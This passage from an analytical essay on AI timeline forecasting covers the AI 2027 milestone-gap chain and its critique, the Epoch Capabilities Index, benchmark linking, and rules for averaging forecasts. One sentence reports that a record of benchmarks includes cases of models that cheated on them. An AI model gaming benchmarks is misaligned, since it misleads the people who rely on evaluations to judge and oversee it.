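| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
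| Specialization | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | All this with 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The medians are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months for feedback loops and from 2 to 144 months for time horizon.

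Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained why its gaps were larger. Its forecasters doubted that progress on small code changes would carry over to very large ones, which might need new kinds of training data. Their biggest disagreement with the other two forecasters was about feedback. They found it hard to believe that anyone could build and check the training data for a task that takes a human six months in much less time than that. They also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, far more slowly than the other two assumed, and thought getting many agents to coordinate would be hard. FutureSearch's median from this model was January 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland.

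The simulation draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because if one capability turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. By the same reasoning as in the three-value example, the median total should then be above 42.5 months, but by less than if the gaps were independent. For lognormal gaps correlated in this way, the median total can't be below the sum of the medians. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, Lifland's 80% interval for the total would run from about 6 months to about 295 months (nearly 25 years).

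These figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, but the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development. They attributed half of progress to algorithms and half to computing power, and assumed AI would speed up only the algorithmic half. In their illustration, the multiplier on that half rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at SC.

The code handled the rise wrongly. The forecasters meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, which is the multiplier minus one. Halfway along, this gives

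1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code interpolated the multiplier itself:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Halfway to SC, AI development would go 1.4 times as fast as in 2024 under the intended rule and twice as fast under the one in the code. Both figures average in progress in computing power, whose pace does not change. The whole 42.5 months would take about 28 calendar months under the intended rule and about 22 under the code's. Fixing the mistake in the simpler model, which extends the time-horizon trend directly to SC, moved its median about nine months later.

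Adding the figures by hand gives a date close to the published result. Lifland's interval for RE-Bench implies saturation around the end of 2026. Adding 22 months, and subtracting about one because companies have better models internally than they release, puts SC in autumn 2028. The simulation's median was December 2028. The difference probably comes partly from the long-tailed gaps and partly from a slowdown in computing power and hiring that is built into the model from about 2028.

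### The critique and what replaced the model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique, and the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

One objection was that the RE-Bench step was pointless. The forecasters fitted a curve to the scores, then replaced the date it gave with their own judgment. They also had to guess the time horizon and doubling time that AIs would have on that future date, although METR had already measured both for current AIs. The authors largely agreed and blamed a lack of time. A source milestone is useful only if forecasters can date it more reliably than the target, and this one added more guesses than it removed.

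Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that, in the model, AI had slowed research a few years earlier. The interpolation bug caused this result. After the fix, the multipliers for past years looked plausible.

The authors did not concede on the time-horizon gap, the largest in Lifland's chain. Lifland had given a 45% probability to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many doublings take 3 / 0.1 = 30 months, so this gap can't be longer than 30 months, however demanding the requirement. Titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AIs start with a time horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

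The authors answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. They now think 45% was too low, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. This is a decent argument that the trend must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when or by how much. The 10% figure was a convenient choice. When Lifland later compared the difficulty of different doublings by intuition, he got a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years.

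A smaller objection is that the chain may contradict itself. Lifland estimated the engineering gap using a doubling time of three months. But in the superexponential case, the AI's horizon has already doubled about six times by then, from 2.5 hours to a working month of 160 hours, and the doubling time has dropped to 1.6 months. The authors conceded that this might be a real inconsistency. It would change the total by only a month or two, but it shows why it is important to check that later links in a chain use the same assumptions as earlier ones.

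Titotal's broadest complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The authors replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that judgment plus a model is better than judgment alone. That is fair, but the corrections were large. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and making a few improvements of the authors' own, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Lifland's all-things-considered median in April 2025 was already 2030, later than either model's, partly because he suspected there were mistakes he hadn't found.

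The authors revised the chain in May 2025, and Lifland's median under the revised version was March 2030. In December they replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. It extends the time-horizon trend to a level that the forecaster thinks is sufficient for AC, with one optional gap on top, and omits the RE-Bench step and the list of seven gaps. The August 2026 version can use coding uplift or revenue instead of time horizon. With Lifland's median settings, the new model reached SC in December 2031. The authors attribute about two years of the delay, compared with their old time-horizon model, to AI's help with research having a weaker effect before SC.

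The new model drops the chain, but its forecasts are still sensitive to guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model, compared with eight in its own. Changing one of the 33, which sets how much easier each doubling gets, could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049.

### Where a gap estimate can come from

The best source is usually one person's answers to both questions. A forecaster who is generally optimistic about AI will tend to give early dates for both milestones, and part of that optimism cancels out in the difference. With several forecasters, the analyst should work out each person's gap before combining them. Suppose three people answer as follows:

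| Forecaster | Source | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| B | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2030** | **2036** | **2 years** |

The medians of the two dates are six years apart, but the median gap is two years, because medians generally can't be added or subtracted. This also applies to a single forecaster's two curves, so it is safer to ask the forecaster directly how long after AC they expect TED-AI to arrive, and whether their answer would change if AC came late.

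Past intervals between similar milestones can also help estimate the size of the shift. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic compared AI performance on METR's tidy tasks and its "messier" ones, which are closer to real work. On messy tasks of less than an hour, the best success rate was about 60%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. An AI had passed that level on tidier tasks 15 months earlier, in November 2023. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. This evidence consists of only two data points, and Jurkovic's final median was just three months, because he expected AIs that could already handle very long projects to have crossed much of the gap on the way.

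A trend can also be used to estimate the time between two milestones. If costs fall fiftyfold a year, the median rate in Epoch AI's data, an AI becomes 30 times cheaper in about ten months. If it must become both 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, and the combined 900-fold improvement proceeds at tenfold a year, it takes three years. Lifland used this kind of calculation to estimate 6.9 months for the cost-and-speed gap, but in December 2025 he found an error in it. He should have counted how many copies of the AI a company could run and how fast each would be, which would have given about 8 months from the RE-Bench data and 23 months from Epoch AI's.

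The rest of the chain, which is most of it, relies on judgment. Lifland's feedback estimate is typical. He guessed that removing automatic scoring from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months, multiplied that by 2 to 10 because really vague tasks are harder still, and then took 10% to 50% of the result because earlier gaps would have covered the rest. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and thought it seemed roughly right. Treating the three guesses as independent lognormals with 80% intervals gives about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of four months rather than six. The difference between the medians hardly matters when the intervals are this wide. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that no existing benchmark could test the estimate, because AIs would saturate all the relevant ones before reaching this part of the chain.

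The seven gaps help locate disagreements that a single fixed shift would have hidden. FutureSearch and Lifland differ by 12 months on feedback loops and by less than one month on specialization, so feedback loops are the more useful topic for them to debate.

### Treating similar definitions as one

Many people who compare AI forecasts ignore the gap between milestones. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of fifteen forecasters and groups, including Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Metaculus, under one "overlapping" definition, that AI can automate most purely cognitive labor with better quality, speed and cost than humans. FutureSearch acknowledges that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The article includes everyone whose definition seemed close enough and describes no adjustment, which amounts to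 setting every gap in the formula to zero.

The chart mainly shows how each person's view changed. If forecasters stick to their own definitions, a constant gap between milestones cancels out when you compare their old and new dates. With almost any reasonable set of gaps, everyone who updated between January and April 2026 would still have moved earlier. Comparisons between people are much weaker, because each person's definition may need a different gap.

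The cancellation fails if the definition changes halfway through a series. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) plots medians for SC, "which we use as a proxy for AGI", at three dates, and describes how the *AI 2027* forecasters drifted later during 2025. Jurkovic's series begins with an SC median of 2028, but its January 2026 figure, the end of 2029, is a median for AGI. Subtracting the one-year gap between SC and AGI that Lifland was using in April 2025 gives SC at the end of 2028, which removes most of the apparent drift. The chart probably understates how far Kokotajlo's and Lifland's SC forecasts slipped, because their later figures are for AC, which is easier than SC.

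## Putting benchmark scores on one scale before forecasting

The methods so far start from dates that forecasters have already produced. An analyst can instead put the benchmark scores on one scale first, then make a single forecast from the combined record. Statistical estimates of each test's difficulty then replace many of the guesses about gaps between milestones. But the forecast is a position on that scale, and someone still has to decide which position corresponds to the event people care about.

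A percentage means different things on different tests, so averaging raw scores doesn't work. In data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Most models also have scores on only some of the tests. Linking solves both problems by estimating how scores on one test translate into scores on another.

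### One equation for every test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link 38 benchmarks at once with a single equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

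WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is

σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1/1.202 = 83%.

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 93% on the easier benchmark. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 14% and GPT-5 57%. The same 1.05-unit difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 43 on the harder one.

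In practice only the scores are known, so Ho and colleagues' software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Two of the numbers have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise infinitely many solutions fit equally well. The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every C and every D changes no score. Doubling every slope while halving every C and D also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, much as defining a temperature scale requires choosing a zero and the size of a degree. A capability of 1 then means only that a model scores 73% on WinoGrande.

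The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores because it would do little to connect the benchmarks. The remaining overlaps make it possible to compare models that have no useful benchmark in common. For example, GPT-2 would score about 0% on FrontierMath, and the newest models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, but models in between have informative scores on both old and new benchmarks.

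### From scores to a forecast

The equation contains no dates, so it doesn't force estimated capability to rise steadily. The best models' estimated capability still rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

This one trend gives a forecast for every benchmark on the scale. On the imaginary hard benchmark, the best score would rise from GPT-5's 57% to 80% after one year and 92% after two. The benchmark would then be nearly useless for measuring progress, but the capability trend could continue on harder benchmarks.

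A capability of 3.2 means little to most readers, so Ho and colleagues translated the scale into METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to a random 60% or so of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, managed 0.75 on its own, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get with so few points. The formula is

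time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58).

The answer is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes, or about three hours, for GPT-5. Reading these values as hours would imply that in 2025 GPT-5 could finish tasks longer than a working month.

Several of the published conversions don't agree with the formula, or with each other:

| Quantity | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon, at 0.55 units a year | About 5 months in the text, about 4 in a footnote | 4.1 months |
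| Capability gain over the three years to October 2028 | 1.65 units in the text, 1.8 in a caption | 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 |
| Capability in October 2028 | About 4.4 | 2.65 + 1.65 = 4.3 |
| Time horizon in October 2028 | 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30) | 1,920 hours at 4.4; 1,330 hours at 4.3 |

At a capability of 4.4 units, the formula gives a time horizon of 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 calendar weeks of round-the-clock time, not 17 weeks. It gives 17 working weeks at 4.12 units and 17 calendar weeks at 4.51.

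Small slips like these matter because capability is in an exponent, so each extra 0.1 units makes the time horizon 45% longer. For the same reason, the uncertainty in the trend matters far more than the slips. Starting from GPT-5, growth of 0.45 units a year leads to a time horizon of 11 working weeks in October 2028, while growth of 0.67 units a year leads to 125 working weeks. That range doesn't include any error in the formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to models with time horizons of hours at most.

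The forecast also depends on which years the trend comes from. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line whose slope could change once, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. If the faster rate continued, the time horizon in October 2028 would be about three working years. The change could be noise, since their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But growth in METR's time horizons also seems to have sped up in 2024, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived later that year. A straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year.

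### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

The ECI is a regularly updated version of this scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97, so one of their units equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year equals 13 to 16 points a year. By the same conversion, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 4.5 to 5.5 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it likewise observed that 5 points roughly matched one doubling.

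Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) on its release on 9 November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That is a gain of 20 points in a year, compared with the 15 a year in the AI Futures Project's August update. Two models are a weak basis for a growth rate, especially when one has just set a record. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for earlier reasoning models but is only one data point. Epoch AI found that the top score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before.

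If 5 points still equalled one doubling, the 24 points gained since GPT-5 would be nearly five doublings, turning three hours into about 84 hours, or two working weeks. That estimate is unreliable because it applies a relationship from 2025 to models far outside the range used to establish it.

The index is an estimate, and its older values shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits it. In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed the statistical method, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The new method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

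Perfect scores are awkward for any method of this kind. Under the equation above, a model can score 100% only if its capability is infinite, so an analyst may have to replace 100% with something slightly lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 2.3 units, more than twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scores on other benchmarks would lower the estimate, but the choice can still matter. Tim H (2026) criticises the new index for this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

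### What linking requires

People who design school exams have worked on this problem for much longer. Ho and colleagues' equation closely resembles those of item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that estimates pupils' ability and question difficulty together.

Linking two tests, or putting their scores on one scale, requires shared questions or shared test takers. Suppose two classes take different exams that share a block of 20 questions. Both classes get 60% on the shared block, but the first gets 70% on the rest of its exam and the second gets 62%. Since the classes did equally well on the shared questions, the second exam is probably harder. Without the shared block, we couldn't tell whether the second exam was harder or the second class was weaker. AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but the same models can take both benchmarks, so their scores can be used to link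 the two.

The overlap only helps if the scores are informative. A model that scores 0% on a benchmark could be slightly too weak for it or far too weak. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before giving a model a general ECI score. For its single-domain indices, such as mathematics, it requires at least two results between 5% and 95%.

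Test conditions also have to stay the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what can vary in an AI evaluation: the benchmark version, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget, the human or model grader, and the date. Any of these can change a score even when the model stays the same. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues use come from outside sources, which generally didn't test every model with the same software.

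Even an unchanged test can stop distinguishing between models once they pass nearly all of it. Costa's record of METR's tasks, SWE-bench, MMLU and other benchmarks includes such ceilings alongside corrections, leaked questions and models that cheated. Ceilings especially affect time horizons. To confirm a horizon of 84 hours, METR would need tasks of about that length, and the model would have to fail some of them. If the model passed nearly everything, the results would show that its horizon was long, but the exact figure would depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

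Putting scores on a single scale assumes that the tests measure one underlying ability. If some pupils are good at algebra and others at geometry, the conversion between algebra and geometry exam scores depends on which pupils took both exams.

### How well the links hold

Costa examined two links directly. His record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 models, which he selected to try to relate capability to training compute.

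METR revised its task suite from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and seven models in Costa's record have results on both. Plotting the new time horizons against the old on logarithmic scales, Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had changed every horizon by the same percentage. At Costa's slope, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 16 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 28 on the new one, and a trend that doubled every five months would double about every four, even though the models were the same. An analyst who combined old results for early models with new results for later ones would get a trend that matched neither version.

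Seven models is a small sample, and the interval only just excludes 1. But leaving out any one model still gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. Costa's method also treats the old results as exact. Errors in them would normally flatten the slope, so they probably don't explain why it is above 1.

The second link connects MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six models had taken both. Costa fitted the same scores on four different scales and got four different slopes. To see what the choice does to a forecast, suppose a model that lies on the fitted line has 90% on MMLU and 75% on MMLU-Pro, and a new model reaches 98% on MMLU:

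| Scale | Slope | New model's predicted score on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, the scale implied by Ho and colleagues' equation | 0.976 | 94% |
| Probit, a similar scale based on the normal curve | 1.043 | 93% |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 | 85.5% |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 | 89% |

The logit and probit scales stretch the distances near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch up. The two tests differ by little more than a constant shift on these scales, but not on the other two scales. Logit and probit are the natural choices for scores that can't go above 100%, which is a point in favour of Ho and colleagues' equation. However, Costa warns that limits at 0% and 100% don't make either scale uniquely correct. He also treats this comparison as a stress test, since MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning.

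Neither link is precise. With so few models, each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differed from 1 only if the difference was about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing models from across the whole range could change those numbers a lot. A 10% error in the slope matters because it would change a three-year forecast by a factor of about 1.6 for a time horizon that doubles every five months.

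Costa proposes that whenever a benchmark's makers revise it, they run both versions on a panel of models selected in advance, from weak to strong and from several developers. This is the AI equivalent of the shared block of exam questions. It would cost more than publishing a new leaderboard, but it would let forecasters keep using the old data.

Another weakness is that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73%, come from METR's time-horizon programme. These appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 models. If METR's tasks favour some kind of ability, all 52 results share that bias, and adding more of them won't remove it. The 73% describes the sample Costa chose, not the whole field. Ho and colleagues draw on 38 benchmarks from many groups, so the quirks of any one source affect their results less, but their link to time horizons still relies entirely on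 METR.

That link is also based only on closed models, because none of the 35 models with downloadable weights in Costa's record had a METR time horizon. A time-horizon forecast for those 35 models would have to assume that the same link holds for them.

### What a single number leaves out

The errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images. They also cite their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two factors explain most of the variation in the scores. The first is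 roughly a model's general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is being good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

Ho and colleagues know that one number can't describe everything a model can do, but hardly anyone had tried to link so many different benchmarks, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. They argue that it works well enough, because the rankings match users' experience of the models and the estimated pace of algorithmic progress broadly agrees with earlier research. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions have an average R² of 0.81. The prediction of time horizons is probably better evidence, because it involved models that weren't used to fit the line. These results support the scale as a summary of benchmarks, but many of those benchmarks are mathematics and reasoning tests with answers that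 are easy to mark.

Epoch AI has since compared its index with real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that the organisation's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judges them by the standards it applies to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, although the index gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable.

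*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index, so a top score doesn't guarantee work of a professional standard.

These are one organisation's tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 on two other tests of professional work. It came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. On the other test, Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Those two scores are not quite comparable, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113. A single scale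 also can't show when a model that leads overall is weak in one field.

How much this matters depends on the forecast's target. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving in general can use the index, because the strengths and weaknesses of individual models partly cancel out. But the labour ministry's target requires AI to outperform professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where AI is weakest. The index could rise for years on gains in mathematics and coding while AI barely improved in that occupation.

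Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help only a little. Because Epoch AI scales each one to the level of its general index, they show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is more advanced in mathematics than in software engineering. To put a date on its target, the ministry would need tests of the occupations it expects AI to master last, and human professionals' results on the same tests for comparison.

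## Averaging forecasts whose definitions differ

Many combined forecasts average published curves about "AGI" or "full automation" without the adjustments described so far. The result can then depend heavily on the averaging rule, and the theory behind these rules assumes that everyone forecast the same event.

### Four averaging rules

Write F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on for the cumulative curves, Q₁(p), Q₂(p) and so on for the dates at which they reach probability p, and w₁, w₂ and so on for weights that add up to 1. The linear pool averages the probabilities at each date:

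F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

Quantile averaging averages the dates at each probability:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + …

On a graph with dates along the bottom, the linear pool averages vertically and quantile averaging horizontally, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes them. The pointwise median takes the middle probability at each date:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), F₂(t), …

The last rule works with odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The geometric mean of odds multiplies them together, each raised to the power of its weight:

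odds of F(t) = (odds of F₁(t))^w₁ × (odds of F₂(t))^w₂ × …

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the linear pool. In an example from Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), two people give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

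The better answer depends on what the 0.1% is based on. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the geometric rule as averaging the experts' evidence, which makes sense if an extreme forecast reflects strong evidence. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, favors the linear pool for someone who would trust either expert but doesn't know which to choose.

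### Two forecasts twenty years apart

Suppose forecast A spreads its probability evenly over 2026–2034 and forecast B spreads its own evenly over 2046–2054. With equal weights, the first two rules give very different results:

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance of arrival in 2034–2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 0% |
| Forecast B | 2047 | 2050 | 2053 | 0% |
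| Linear pool | 2028 | Anywhere from 2034 to 2046 | 2052 | 0% |
| Quantile averaging | 2037 | 2040 | 2043 | 100% |

Quantile averaging puts all the probability in 2036–2044, where neither forecaster put any. The linear pool keeps two separate blocks with half the probability in each. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same difference when averaging two bell curves, where the linear pool has two peaks and the quantile average has one.

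If A and B are about the same event, 2036–2044 may be a reasonable forecast. Perhaps A assumed that computing power would grow too fast, B assumed that it would grow too slowly, and the truth is in between. If A and B rest on rival theories and only one can be right, the two blocks are a better description. But if A is about the Automated Coder and B is about full automation of labor, both forecasts could be exactly right, and neither event would happen in 2036–2044. The linear pool at least puts no probability on that period, but its 50% chance by 2034 is still wrong for both events, since A gives the Automated Coder a 100% chance by then and B gives full automation a 0% chance.

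The other two rules handle this example badly. The median of two numbers is their average, so with two forecasts the pointwise median equals the linear pool, and the median of the dates equals the quantile average. With an odd number of forecasts, taking the median of the probabilities or of the dates gives the same curve. If a third forecast, C, covers 2030–2038, the median is C, and A and B affect the result only by putting C in the middle.

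The geometric mean of odds doesn't produce a complete curve. Until 2034 the combined probability is zero because B's odds are zero. From 2046 it is 100% because A's odds are infinite. Between those dates A's odds are already infinite while B's are still zero, so their product is undefined.

### One milestone inside another

Suppose one forecast gives an easier milestone a 90% chance of arriving by some year, and another gives a harder milestone, which can't arrive without the easier one, a 20% chance. The linear pool gives 55%. The odds are 9 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. Neither number is the probability of either milestone. Kept separate, the two forecasts imply a 20% chance that both milestones will have arrived by that year, a 70% chance that only the easier one will have, and a 10% chance that neither will have.

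The 55% can still be useful, for example if a contract pays out when "AGI" arrives but doesn't define the term. If a court is equally likely to adopt either definition, the chance of a payout by that year is 55%. The weights are then the court's chances of choosing each definition, and don't depend on how much anyone trusts the forecasters.

In the special case where the two arrival dates are perfectly correlated, quantile averaging gives a forecast for the date halfway between the two events, though it is hard to think of a decision that depends on that date.

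The pointwise median can be worse than either, because it can depend on which milestone more people forecast. Suppose 51 people forecast the easier milestone and all give 90%, while 49 forecast the harder one and all give 20%. The median is 90%. If two of the 51 had been asked about the harder milestone instead and answered 20%, the median would have been 20%.

### What the theory assumes

Statisticians have studied these rules in detail for forecasters who answer the same question. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, shows that the linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, but the quantile average always has a smaller variance. In the example with A and B, both methods give a mean of 2040. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10.3 years for the linear pool and 2.3 years for the quantile average.

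They also tested both rules on professional forecasts of American economic growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. According to *Forecast combinations*, Busetti later found that quantile averaging also beat the linear and geometric rules when the individual forecasts had large biases.

The linear pool is wider because its variance includes disagreement. It equals the average variance of the forecasts plus the variance of their means, here 5.3 + 100 = 105.3. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, find that if the individual variances are right on average, the disagreement term makes the pool's already excessive variance even larger, and they recommend removing it. Doing that here would center A and B on the same date, giving a range of 2036–2044. If A and B forecast different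 milestones, this would remove the real twenty-year gap between them.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. For example, suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the event will happen than if it won't. Each therefore forecasts 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. All four rules give 80%, which is too cautious.

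This is the argument for extremizing, or pushing an average towards 0% or 100%. In the example, squaring the average odds turns 80% into the correct 94%. Ranjan and Gneiting's method adjusts the linear pool using a curve with two parameters. Setting both to 1 changes nothing, and setting both to 2 turns 80% into 90%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimates these parameters from past forecasts with known outcomes. No such data exist for the arrival of AGI.

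There is also an argument for leaving the pool alone, because linear pooling can correct overconfidence. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that linear pooling tends to increase spread, and individual forecasts are often too narrow in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has worked so well in other fields.

All these results apply only when every forecast is scored against the same outcome. Two definitions produce two outcomes, so calibration is undefined for the average. If the easier milestone arrives on time and the harder one doesn't, nobody can say whether the event assigned 55% happened.

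Averaging also can't cancel the difference between the forecast dates for the Automated Coder and HLMI, because that difference isn't an error. Even a perfect forecaster would give the Automated Coder an earlier date than HLMI.

Extremizing is the least justified step, because it relies on forecasters having separate evidence about the same event. The 90% and 20% could both come from one person who has all the available evidence, and squaring the odds would still raise the combined forecast from 60% to 69%, even though there is no further evidence to add. Whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast also depends on which milestones are included. With a third, still harder milestone at 5%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 33%, and extremizing lowers it to 19%.

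### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts' October 2023 survey offers a real case in which the definitions are so similar that merging them is tempting. HLMI covers every *task* and FAOL every *occupation*, and the original analysis kept the two curves separate. Adamczewski combined the answers into a single estimate of when "all tasks or occupations" could be automated:

| Curve | Averaging rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
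|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Linear pool of respondents | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Linear pool of respondents | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged | Pointwise median of respondents | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

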